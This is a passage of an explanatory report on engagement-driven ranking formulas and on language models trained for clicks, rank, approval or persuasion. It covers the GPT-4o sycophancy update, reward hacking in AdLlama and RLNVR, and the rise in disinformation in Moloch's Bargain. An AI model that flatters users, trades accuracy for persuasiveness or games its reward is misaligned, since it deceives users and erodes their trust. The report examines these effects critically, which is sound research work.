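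Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are. Ugander told Stanford News that if false news spread mainly through long chains, platforms could warn readers about stories that had spread that way. This remedy now looks less promising, because the shape of a cascade doesn't distinguish a false story from an equally popular true one.

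### Distance between content and reader

These estimates all average conversion over readers. Brooks and Porter instead make it depend on how far a post's opinion is from the reader's. They place opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people accept and share a post only if its opinion is within a fixed distance of their own. Their "opinion reproduction number" R is the share of receptive people times the average number of contacts, as in the first section.

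Suppose people have five contacts on average, opinions are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and people accept posts within 0.2 of their own view. A post at 0.5 is acceptable to the 40% of people with views from 0.3 to 0.7, so R = 0.4 × 5 = 2. A post at 0.1 is acceptable to 30%, so R = 1.5. A post at either end of the scale is acceptable to only 20%, so R = 1, which is the threshold.

Moderate posts can spread less than one-sided posts when the audience is split. If half the readers are close to 0.1 and half close to 0.9, nobody accepts a post at 0.5. A post at 0.1 or 0.9 has R = 2.5, so an optimiser maximising R would choose one side.

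Brooks and Porter's simulations also suggest that longer chains don't always mean stronger spread. At the same acceptance distance, the longest chains appeared when people had about four contacts, which gives an R of 1.6. With many more contacts, posts reached more people through shorter chains.

Brooks and Porter didn't fit their formula to platform data. The formula assumes that a person's opinion is unrelated to who their contacts are, whereas people often follow others who agree with them. If 60% of a typical sharer's contacts accept an extreme post, instead of the 20% in the whole population, R is 3 instead of 1. A survey of the whole population would then underestimate how well the post spreads among the people likely to see it.

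## Ranking systems that combine several predicted responses

Brooks and Porter had to assume how readers respond to a post, but large platforms predict each reader's response. When someone opens a feed on Facebook, X or TikTok, a model estimates how likely that person is to like, reply to or share each available post, and a formula combines these estimates into one score per post. The posts with the highest scores appear first.

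Such a feed is an optimiser with direct control over exposure, because readers may never scroll down to a post with a low score.

### The weights X has published

Twitter, now X, released much of its ranking code in March 2023 and the weights shortly afterwards. As Li and Gao (2026) describe in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the system gathered about 1,500 posts for each request, roughly half of them from accounts the reader followed. It then predicted the chance of each kind of response and added the chances up with weights:

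score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The chances are forecasts, which can be right or wrong. The weights are the company's decision about how much each response is worth.

Later releases left the weights out. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it relied on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The release of 15 May 2026 included a ranking model adapted from the language model Grok, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), but still omitted the numeric weights.

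X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) lists most of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It has since changed some weights. The newest figures, from late 2026, come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. They are less certain than the August figures because Mick is a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

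In the table, a dash marks the absence of a comparable figure.

| Predicted response | April 2023 | August 2026 | Late 2026 | Nearest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the post | – | 0.4 | 0.274 | Exposure |
| Looks at it, per second | – | 0.004 | – | Retention |
| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 | – | – | Retention |
| Likes it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 | Conversion |
| Follows the author | – | 4 | 4 | Conversion, but to the author |
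| Replies | 13.5 | 5 | – | Unclear |
| Replies to someone who follows them back | – | 20 | 20 | Unclear |
| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 | – | – | Unclear |
| Reposts it | 1 | 1 | – | Onward transmission |
| Sends it in a private message | – | 5 | 5 | Onward transmission |
| Copies the link | – | 20 | 20 | Onward transmission |
| Marks it "not interested" | −74, with mutes and blocks | −43.2 | −55.72 | Failed conversion |
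| Reports it | −369 | −234 | −234 | Failed conversion |

Replies don't fit any factor because a reply can be praise, a question or an insult.

Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will respond in some way, not the number of people who have already done so. After the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X added a note to the code to correct them. Antipov explains that the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

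X also adjusts the sum afterwards. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the August code, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75%, as do reposts and replies from accounts the reader follows. A repost from a followed account therefore starts at a disadvantage to that account's original posts.

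Adding these predictions is less crude than adding e, k, c and t would be. Each prediction starts from the moment the feed shows the post, so the chance that someone copies the link is already a product of the chances that they notice the post, keep reading and decide to pass it on. But X's score is not an estimate of R, because none of the published terms measures how many new people a repost or a copied link would reach.

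### Facebook's points and TikTok's formula

What outsiders know about Facebook and TikTok comes mainly from leaks. In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, published the points from internal documents:

| Response | Points in 2018 | Nearest factor |
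|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | Conversion |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | Unclear, since it may express anger |
| Reshare without text | 5 | Onward transmission |
| Reshare with substantial text | 30 | Onward transmission |
| Substantial comment | 30 | Unclear |

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the person responding was to the person who posted. A long comment from a friend, whether delighted or furious, could therefore outweigh dozens of likes from strangers.

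The reported TikTok formula has the same form. Smith (2021), in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, took it from an internal document that presented it as a simplified version:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted chance, E is an expected amount and V is the value that TikTok gives to each response. Playing a video is closest to exposure, and playtime is closest to retention. The article gave no numbers for V, so the formula shows which responses count but not which ones matter most. This version has no term for sharing, so a video could get a high score if everyone watched it to the end and nobody shared it. TikTok can find the next viewer without anyone sharing it.

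### Clicks multiplied by purchases

Online shops have a clearer goal than social platforms, and one of the best-known product formulas comes from the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*:

chance of click and purchase = chance of click × chance of purchase after a click

The second factor is hard to estimate. Suppose 1,000 shoppers see a camera and 40 click on it. An ordinary model learns purchase rates only from those 40, because only they show whether a click leads to a purchase. But the shop then uses the model to rank cameras for everyone, including people like the other 960, who are probably less keen on cameras. This mismatch is called sample selection bias. The data are also scarce, since only about 4% of the displays in Alibaba's data led to a click.

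Ma and colleagues got around this by training a model to predict whether the shopper clicked and whether the shopper both clicked and bought. Both outcomes are known for every display, since a shopper who didn't click didn't buy through it. The model adjusts its two factors until the first fits the clicks and their product fits the purchases across all 1,000 shoppers. It thus learns the second factor, the purchase rate after a click, only through the product. Predicting purchases per display and dividing by predicted clicks works less well, because dividing one very small estimate by another can give a chance above 1.

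The method doesn't remove the bias completely, because nobody observes what the 960 who didn't click would have done if they had. *ESCM²* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) argues that the 2018 model still puts the purchase rate too high. This matters less for ranking, since people who wouldn't click won't buy either way, than for a shop deciding whether a bigger picture, which would draw in less interested people, is worth the space.

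Advertising systems still use multiplication. Meta's ad auction multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the viewer will take the action the advertiser is paying for, and then adds a score for the quality of the ad. YouTube's recommendation system has also combined its predictions by weighted multiplication, with weights that engineers tuned by hand (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*). The weights are presumably exponents, because multiplying every video's score by the same constant wouldn't change the order. X's 2026 code adds its predictions together instead.

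### Two posts that swap places

A platform has to rank two posts that each link to a petition. One post is startling and gets more people to tap its link, but fewer of those people sign.

| Post | Taps the link | Signs after tapping | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startling | 10% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Plain | 5% | 6% | 0.11 | 0.003 |

With equal weights, the sum ranks the startling post first, while the product ranks the plain one first. If the platform shows each post to 10,000 people, the startling post gets 20 signatures and the plain one gets 30.

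A sum can also rank the two posts correctly if its second term is signatures per viewer instead of signatures per tap. If signatures have a weight of w, the startling post scores 0.1 + 0.002w and the plain one 0.05 + 0.003w, so the plain post comes first whenever w is above 50. This is one reason to give rare actions large weights, as X does with copied links. But the threshold depends on the posts being compared. If 20% of viewers tapped the startling post and it still produced two signatures per thousand viewers, w would have to be above 150.

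### Can a like stand in for a reply?

In a weighted sum, any response can make up for the lack of another. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable content on X. They divide responses into quick ones (likes and reposts) and slow ones (replies and quotes, which require writing something). In their data from the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total number of responses, replies made up 33% of the responses to posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46% of the responses to posts linking to high-credibility ones. Posts linking to low-credibility sites can still reach the top through likes and reposts.

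A simulation of the 2023 ranking system tested other scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. A threshold rule worked better. It took away part of a post's score if the post had too few predicted replies and quotes, regardless of its predicted likes. As in a product, one very low term lowered the whole score. In the simulation, this rule moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing total engagement.

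Facebook's experience suggests that weights can matter more than that. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, report that in September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. These findings were internal, and the change removed a signal of anger altogether, which Li and Gao couldn't test with X's list of responses.

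Treating replies as thoughtful is also a problem. In August 2026, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* followed 715 American users of X who had installed a browser extension and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Engadget reports in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, pointed to the heavy weight the algorithm gives replies, which made up less than 7% of interactions. When people reply in anger to an offensive post, the system learns to show them more posts like it.

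X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry enough to respond). He wrote that X had since given it a "15x boost" for posts by friends. In the August code, X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 for people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier also claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget cites no data for this.

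Li and Gao's threshold could therefore make this problem worse. They judged success by the credibility of the sites that posts link to, but an insulting post with no link, or a link to a respectable newspaper, would pass the threshold because of the replies it gets.

### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with what its users wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected posts from the ranked feeds of about 800 users, along with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. The users then rated posts from both sets without knowing which was which.

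Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts. They slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but did not prefer its political posts.

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see each post, and built a third feed from the answers. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed. It also showed people fewer posts from the other political side, since they tended to want posts from their own. A platform that ranked posts by stated preferences instead of predicted clicks and replies might therefore get a calmer but narrower feed.

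Both this audit and the 2026 study describe American users, and X has changed its weights since the audit. The 2026 study also didn't randomly assign users to feeds, so it can't separate the effect of the reply weight from the effect of the kinds of posts available on X.

### What authors learn

An audit of this kind measures how ranking selects among posts that already exist. Ranking can also change what people write. The audit can miss this effect because the chronological feed contains posts by the same authors, who have had years to learn what the ranking promotes.

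Suppose 20% of new posts are angry and ranking raises that to 30% of what people see. Authors notice that angry posts do well, and after a year 30% of new posts are angry. If ranking has the same effect on the odds as before, angry posts now make up about 42% of the ranked feed. An audit would compare the ranked feed with current new posts and report a gap of 12 points, although the share of angry posts in the feed is 22 points higher than it would have been without ranking.

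Some of the evidence that authors respond in this way comes from Facebook's own staff. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal report from 2019 in which European political parties complained that the 2018 change had pushed them towards negative messages. One party in Poland said the algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. A party has an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its own attacks, and nobody could check what it would have posted otherwise.

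Individual users seem to learn too. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who got more likes and reposts than usual for an outraged post were more likely to express outrage later. In two experiments that controlled the feedback on a simulated feed, participants moved towards whichever kind of post was rewarded. The reward was approval from other people, so users would learn something even on a platform with no ranking. Ranking adds to the reward by showing successful posts to more people.

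When a company publishes its ranking formula, authors can read what it rewards instead of having to work it out. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned of this in 2023, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, and by 2026 users such as Mick were turning each release into advice on what to post. X seems to be trying to counter this. According to Mick, it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click on 19 November 2026, three months after it published the weight of 20 for copied links. A post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that X had turned on the final switch.

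He also found a rule, not yet active, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes. X calls this "negativity". One would expect a high ratio of reposts to likes for the petition that spread because people wanted to complain about it.

### The case for engagement signals, and the effects on attitudes

The platforms defend engagement signals by arguing that they reveal people's interests without requiring extra effort. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes systems that infer interests from what people like, comment on and watch, along with thousands of other signals. Meta now also lets Facebook users describe what they want in their own words, which a language model interprets. It gives no data on whether this makes people more satisfied or how many users do it.

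A chronological feed also has drawbacks. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw roughly half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Facebook's full system was therefore reducing the share from such sources, probably because it also penalised them directly, whereas Li and Gao examined only the scoring formula.

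The switch had no detectable effect on political polarisation or knowledge. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), a companion experiment, cut users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable change in attitudes. Both experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while authors kept writing for everyone else, so neither could measure how authors would adapt to the change.

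Newer experiments on X have found effects, mostly small ones. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days before the 2024 election. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. That is a small change for one person, though the researchers note that Americans' average feelings had taken about three years to change by a similar amount.

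Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, though their party loyalty and feelings about the other party didn't change. The opposite switch had no comparable effect. Users had begun to follow conservative activists while they had the ranked feed, and kept following them after the ranking stopped. If the same happened on Facebook, switching the algorithm off for three months in 2020 would have come too late to undo its effects.

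## Language models trained for clicks, engagement or persuasion

Training a language model on the kind of score a ranking system uses changes the writing itself, whereas the ranking system chooses among posts that people have already written. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several texts for one prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

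Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. They then reward the language model for producing text that the reward model scores highly, whether or not people would rate it highly too.

### Ads trained on clicks

Since November 2023, Meta has offered advertisers a tool that rewords their ads. An advertiser enters ad text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five versions at once. Early models learned by imitating curated rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, trained on click rates.

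Their data came from advertisers who had written several texts by hand for the same ad. The picture and the target audience stayed the same, so only the wording or chance could explain a difference in clicks. Jiang and colleagues used texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and built about seven million pairs with a winner and a loser in each. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the scores predict the winner:

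P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time. Guessing would get 50%.

Some of this weakness comes from chance variation in the clicks. At a click rate of 3%, 2,000 showings bring about 60 clicks, and chance often shifts that number by eight. If one text is really 10% better than another and each is shown 2,000 times, the better one gets more clicks only about 71% of the time. Even a judge that always picked the better text would therefore agree with the click data only about 71% of the time. A judge that agreed with such data 57% of the time would pick the better text about two times in three. Many texts had more than 2,000 showings, so the highest achievable agreement was probably above 71%.

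A reward model this weak can still be useful, because the training draws on millions of texts. But the language model can also raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the text got worse, with irrelevant or repetitive passages, and the ads tended to get longer. Jiang and colleagues therefore subtracted two penalties from the reward, one for length and one for drifting from the original model. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small test with human readers to choose which version to keep. AdLlama's success therefore depends partly on people rejecting text that scored well for clicks.

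In a ten-week live test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Based on the standard error, the plausible range for this increase is about 1% to 13%. A simpler comparison, dividing total clicks by total showings in each group, gives 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the other model, a difference of 13%.

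Better wording may not explain all of the increase in click rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations each, compared with 16.8 in the other group, although they did not make more ads. Meta's delivery system favours the best-performing variation, so having more variations could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, say that purchases would have been a better target but are too rare to train on. If 6.7% more people click but the share of clickers who buy falls by more than 6.3%, the advertiser sells less. The test measured clicks, showings, ads and variations, so its results don't show whether this happened or whether the ads became less truthful.

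### Pages trained to rank first

Search engines also control exposure, since a page at the top of the results gets more readers than one further down. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to rewrite pages to rank higher. Standard ranking programs ordered the pages, and the competitors were other language models, so no people took part.

Each contest started with five models given the same short document, which human judges had rated as highly relevant to a search query. Over 30 rounds, the models rewrote their documents, and the only feedback they received was the resulting ranking. Mordo and colleagues trained the model to write more like the highest-ranked versions from practice contests and less like the lowest-ranked ones. This method needs no separate reward model.

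The best trained model won 60% of rounds against untrained rivals of several kinds, and the strongest rival won 11%. Five equal competitors would win 20% each. Much of the gain came from training against opponents, since a version trained on isolated rewrites won only 29%.

The gain also depended on the ranking program. When Mordo and colleagues tested the best model on three programs it hadn't trained on, it won only 27–29% of rounds. A version trained on a different program won 44–58% on programs it hadn't trained on. Some of what a model learns therefore seems specific to one ranking program.

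Mordo and colleagues estimated the share of sentences in each rewrite that followed from the original document. In most rounds, the trained model stayed more faithful than its untrained rivals, although training for rank alone might be expected to make it drift from the original. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the rivals were also rewriting to rank highly. The starting documents were also already relevant to the query, so a model had little to gain by moving away from them. The result might differ for a publisher whose page barely answers the query.

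The trained model's lead was largest at the start and shrank as rivals moved towards similar documents. When several trained models competed, their documents became more alike, and their ranking performance did not change significantly. Only one page can come first, so publishers can't all gain exposure by training their models.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Retention is harder to reward than clicks or rank because someone has to check later what people remember. The closest example is a product update that rewarded approval.

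On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

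The answer with the highest weighted sum can change suddenly in this way. Suppose the main reward takes off one point for a flattering answer and user ratings add 1.5 points for it. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher when 1.5w is greater than 1 − w, which means when w is above 0.4. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.35 would leave the honest answer ahead, but raising it further to 0.45 would put the flattering one ahead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own.

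OpenAI's explanation is also an after-the-fact diagnosis, not an experimental result. The update changed other things, including how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought the combination might have caused the problem. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require testing a version of the update without them.

The tests before release didn't stop the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward, it measured what users liked. Users who like flattery when they rate single answers will probably like it in a trial too.

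Approval is a poor proxy for retention. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading an answer, but that person may forget a compliment within minutes and remember an unwelcome correction for years. Approval is closer to conversion, since people tend to approve of what they accept, but it is an imperfect measure of that too because people can enjoy praise without believing it. Rewarding retention would require testing what users remembered a week later, which would make training slow.

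### Persuasion and accuracy

The best evidence on conversion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). Almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers measured persuasion by how much people's agreement with a political statement changed.

To make the chatbot more persuasive, researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This optimises replies for predicted persuasiveness without changing the model that writes them. Training aimed at persuasion raised the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changes to the instructions raised it by up to 27%.

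Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims. This would produce more false claims even at a constant error rate, but the share of accurate claims also fell. If a chatbot goes from 20 claims with 80% correct to 30 claims with 70% correct, the number of false claims rises from four to nine. One possible reason for the drop in accuracy is that a model pushed to supply more evidence runs out of solid facts.

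When the researchers contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained. This is better evidence of retention than a thumbs-up, although the reward did not depend on whether the effect lasted.

As in most laboratory studies, exposure was fixed. The participants had agreed to a political conversation with a chatbot, which few people would choose in ordinary life. If a fact-heavy style made half the participants leave before it had any effect, a 51% gain among the rest would not make up for the loss, since 0.5 × 1.51 is about 0.76.

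*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI systems outperformed champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving real money is stronger evidence of conversion than changing a survey rating. But a comparison with human experts can't separate the effect of training for persuasion from a model's other advantages, such as quick recall of facts.

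### Posts rewarded for engagement

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a very small language model to write posts about news articles, using real engagement on the social network Bluesky. They scored each human post that linked to an article as

(9 × reposts) + (4 × replies) + likes

and then subtracted the author's average score on recent posts with links.

Subtracting an author's usual score is meant to make famous and obscure authors comparable, but it only partly succeeds. An author who usually scores 1,000 and gets 1,100 is 100 points up, while one who usually scores 10 and gets 100 is only 90 points up, despite doing ten times as well as usual.

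The formula does not reward sharing separately either. A post with ten reposts and no likes scores the same as one with 90 likes and no reposts, although only the first can spread from person to person. Even a score based on reposts alone would mix exposure with onward transmission.

Krishnan and Evans scored the model's texts by comparing them with past posts, without putting the texts online. They multiplied a text's similarity to each past post by that post's success, rated from 0 to 1, and used the highest product as the reward. A text with a similarity of 0.9 to a moderately successful post (0.5) would earn 0.45, while one with a similarity of 0.6 to the most successful post (1) would earn 0.6. The model can therefore earn a higher reward by imitating a more successful post that is less related to its topic.

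In one training run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. By step 100 it had settled on a single formula, the article's headline followed by a link, and all eight of its drafts for an article were identical. The way the method calculates progress helps explain why it got stuck there:

advantage = (score − average score of the eight drafts) / standard deviation

Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight drafts are identical, they get the same score and Krishnan and Evans set their advantage to zero, so nothing pushes the model towards a different kind of post.

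Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for drafts that were too similar, and the model began repeating phrases and hashtags within each post. When several penalties together outweighed the reward, it copied its own instructions. They partly fixed these problems by reducing the penalties and varying the prompts. In a preliminary test on six prompts, the share of complete posts rose from 67% to 100%, and the share with a lot of repetition fell from 28% to 17%. Six prompts are too few to establish much, and the test doesn't show whether anyone would have shared the posts.

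The reward also had no term for accuracy. Given an article about the delivery company DoorDash buying its British rival Deliveroo, a later version of the model wrote that DoorDash was getting an offer from Deliveroo. The original model had made the same mistake, so training didn't introduce it, but a score based on similarity to popular posts does little to correct such errors.

A newer system has better data on sharing but doesn't use it as a reward. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on the histories of users of a Chinese short-video platform. Given a user's history and a new video, the simulator predicts whether that user will like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on it. It was right about shares 71% of the time, only slightly better than the underlying language model's 69%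 without this training.

Li and colleagues then used the simulator to train a second, smaller model that recommends existing books, films or local businesses to people and writes nothing itself. Its reward was only the rating from 1 to 5 that the simulator predicted the person would give. The framework would allow a weighted sum of several responses, so a company could put all the weight on shares, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

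When choosing from a set of books, the small model picked the person's preferred book 41.9% of the time. A model of the same size that had learned by imitating the simulator did so 39.5% of the time. In a test of ten recommendations in a row, the first model also received the most reward, but the simulator both played the user and assigned the reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this measures success in the simulation, not real satisfaction.

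So neither system shows what happens when a model is trained on onward transmission alone. Bluesky's public counts couldn't serve as the reward for such training, because they don't show who accepted a post or even who read it.

### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, simulated 20 audience members, who each read two competing messages and chose which product to buy, candidate to support or post to like.

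El and Zou tried two training methods. In the first, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the second, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Throughout, they instructed the models to stay faithful to their source material.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% increase in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation in elections, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. For sales and elections, the gain and the harm come from different training runs. The next table pairs gains and harms from the same run.

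| Task and model | Trained on | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winners | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | Winners and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Winners | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
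| Social media, Llama | Winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 6.3% sales gain comes from the first row, where deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive pitches comes from the second row. Similarly, the election gain comes from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. Comparing gains and harms from the same run doesn't always make the result milder, since Llama's election disinformation rose by 26.2%.

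The gains also come at a rival's expense, not from an increase in total sales or votes. Two equally good models would each win half the choices, so 56.3% is 6.3 percentage points above a tie. At that rate, the trained seller makes 29% more sales than its untrained rival. But every simulated customer has to buy one of the two products, so the rival loses whatever the trained seller gains. If both sellers were trained, each would again win half the sales, but any increase in deceptive pitches would remain, which El and Zou call a race to the bottom.

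All three tasks come closest to measuring conversion, including the "engagement" task, in which the audience chose which post to like. The audience had to read both messages, so an eye-catching one gained no extra readers, and nobody had to remember a message or pass it on.

### Small numbers behind large percentages

The large percentages start from low baselines. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items, so the 188.6% increase in flagged social media posts is a rise from about 17 to 49. The 14.0% increase for sales pitches is from about 23 to 27, and the 22.3% increase for election statements is from about 58 to 71. Chance alone would often shift the difference between the two counts by about seven for sales and eleven for elections. The social media increase is much too large to explain this way, but the other two could easily be noise. El and Zou's margin of error comes from running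 the checking model three times on the results, not from repeating the training.

They also repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. The original audience included fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, with short biographies. Members of the second were described only by age, sex, education level, income and place of residence. Populist language and deceptive pitches still increased, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

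The measured rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts depended heavily on the baseline. The rise was 189% with the first audience and 77% with the second, although the trained model's rate was 4.79% both times. The entire difference came from the untrained model, which happened to be flagged 1.66% of the time in the first case and 2.70% in the second, even though its instructions mentioned no audience.

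"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any figure that wasn't in the source. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model's post gave no number, while one of the trained models wrote that the bomb had killed 80, which counts as disinformation. The check would miss a false claim without a number in it.

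Selection by the audience can raise the rate of such errors only so far. Suppose a share p of posts contains an invented figure, and such a post beats one without an invented figure with probability q. Among the winners of pairs, the share is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With p = 2% and q = 0.7, about 2.8% of winning posts contain invented figures, a rise of 39%. Even if posts with invented figures always beat posts without them, the share would slightly less than double, to just under 4%. Qwen's rate almost tripled in the main experiment, so copying the winners can't fully explain the increase. In the second experiment, posts with invented figures would have had to win about 90% of the time for the rate to rise from 2.70% to 4.79%.

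It seems more likely that the trained model quotes figures more often and gets some of them wrong. If so, the audience might be rewarding detail rather than falsehood. Counting errors per figure would test this. Comparing the trained models with one trained on randomly picked messages would show whether some of the increase comes from the extra training itself. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

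Disinformation fell in one group, Llama's social media posts. The share flagged as disinformation dropped from 7.78% to 5.53%, while Llama's share of likes rose to 52.4%. Competing for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate, and the effect may depend on what errors the model makes to begin with.

El and Zou checked one result with 38 people, who compared pairs of descriptions for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it in 55.9%. The agreement is impressive, but El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent even though the same people and products recurred, so the result is less certain than they calculated. The participants also saw only the two descriptions, so if one mentioned a silicone case, they could not check whether the product was made of silicone. Real customers could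 find out after delivery and leave a bad review.

When El and Zou tried to train gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards blocked the election task but allowed the other two.

### A reward for the whole product

None of these experiments rewarded R itself. Meta's live test didn't measure retention, conversion or onward transmission, so the extra clicks may not have raised R. Nobody knows whether the participants who preferred Llama's descriptions would have noticed them in a shop or mentioned the products to a friend.

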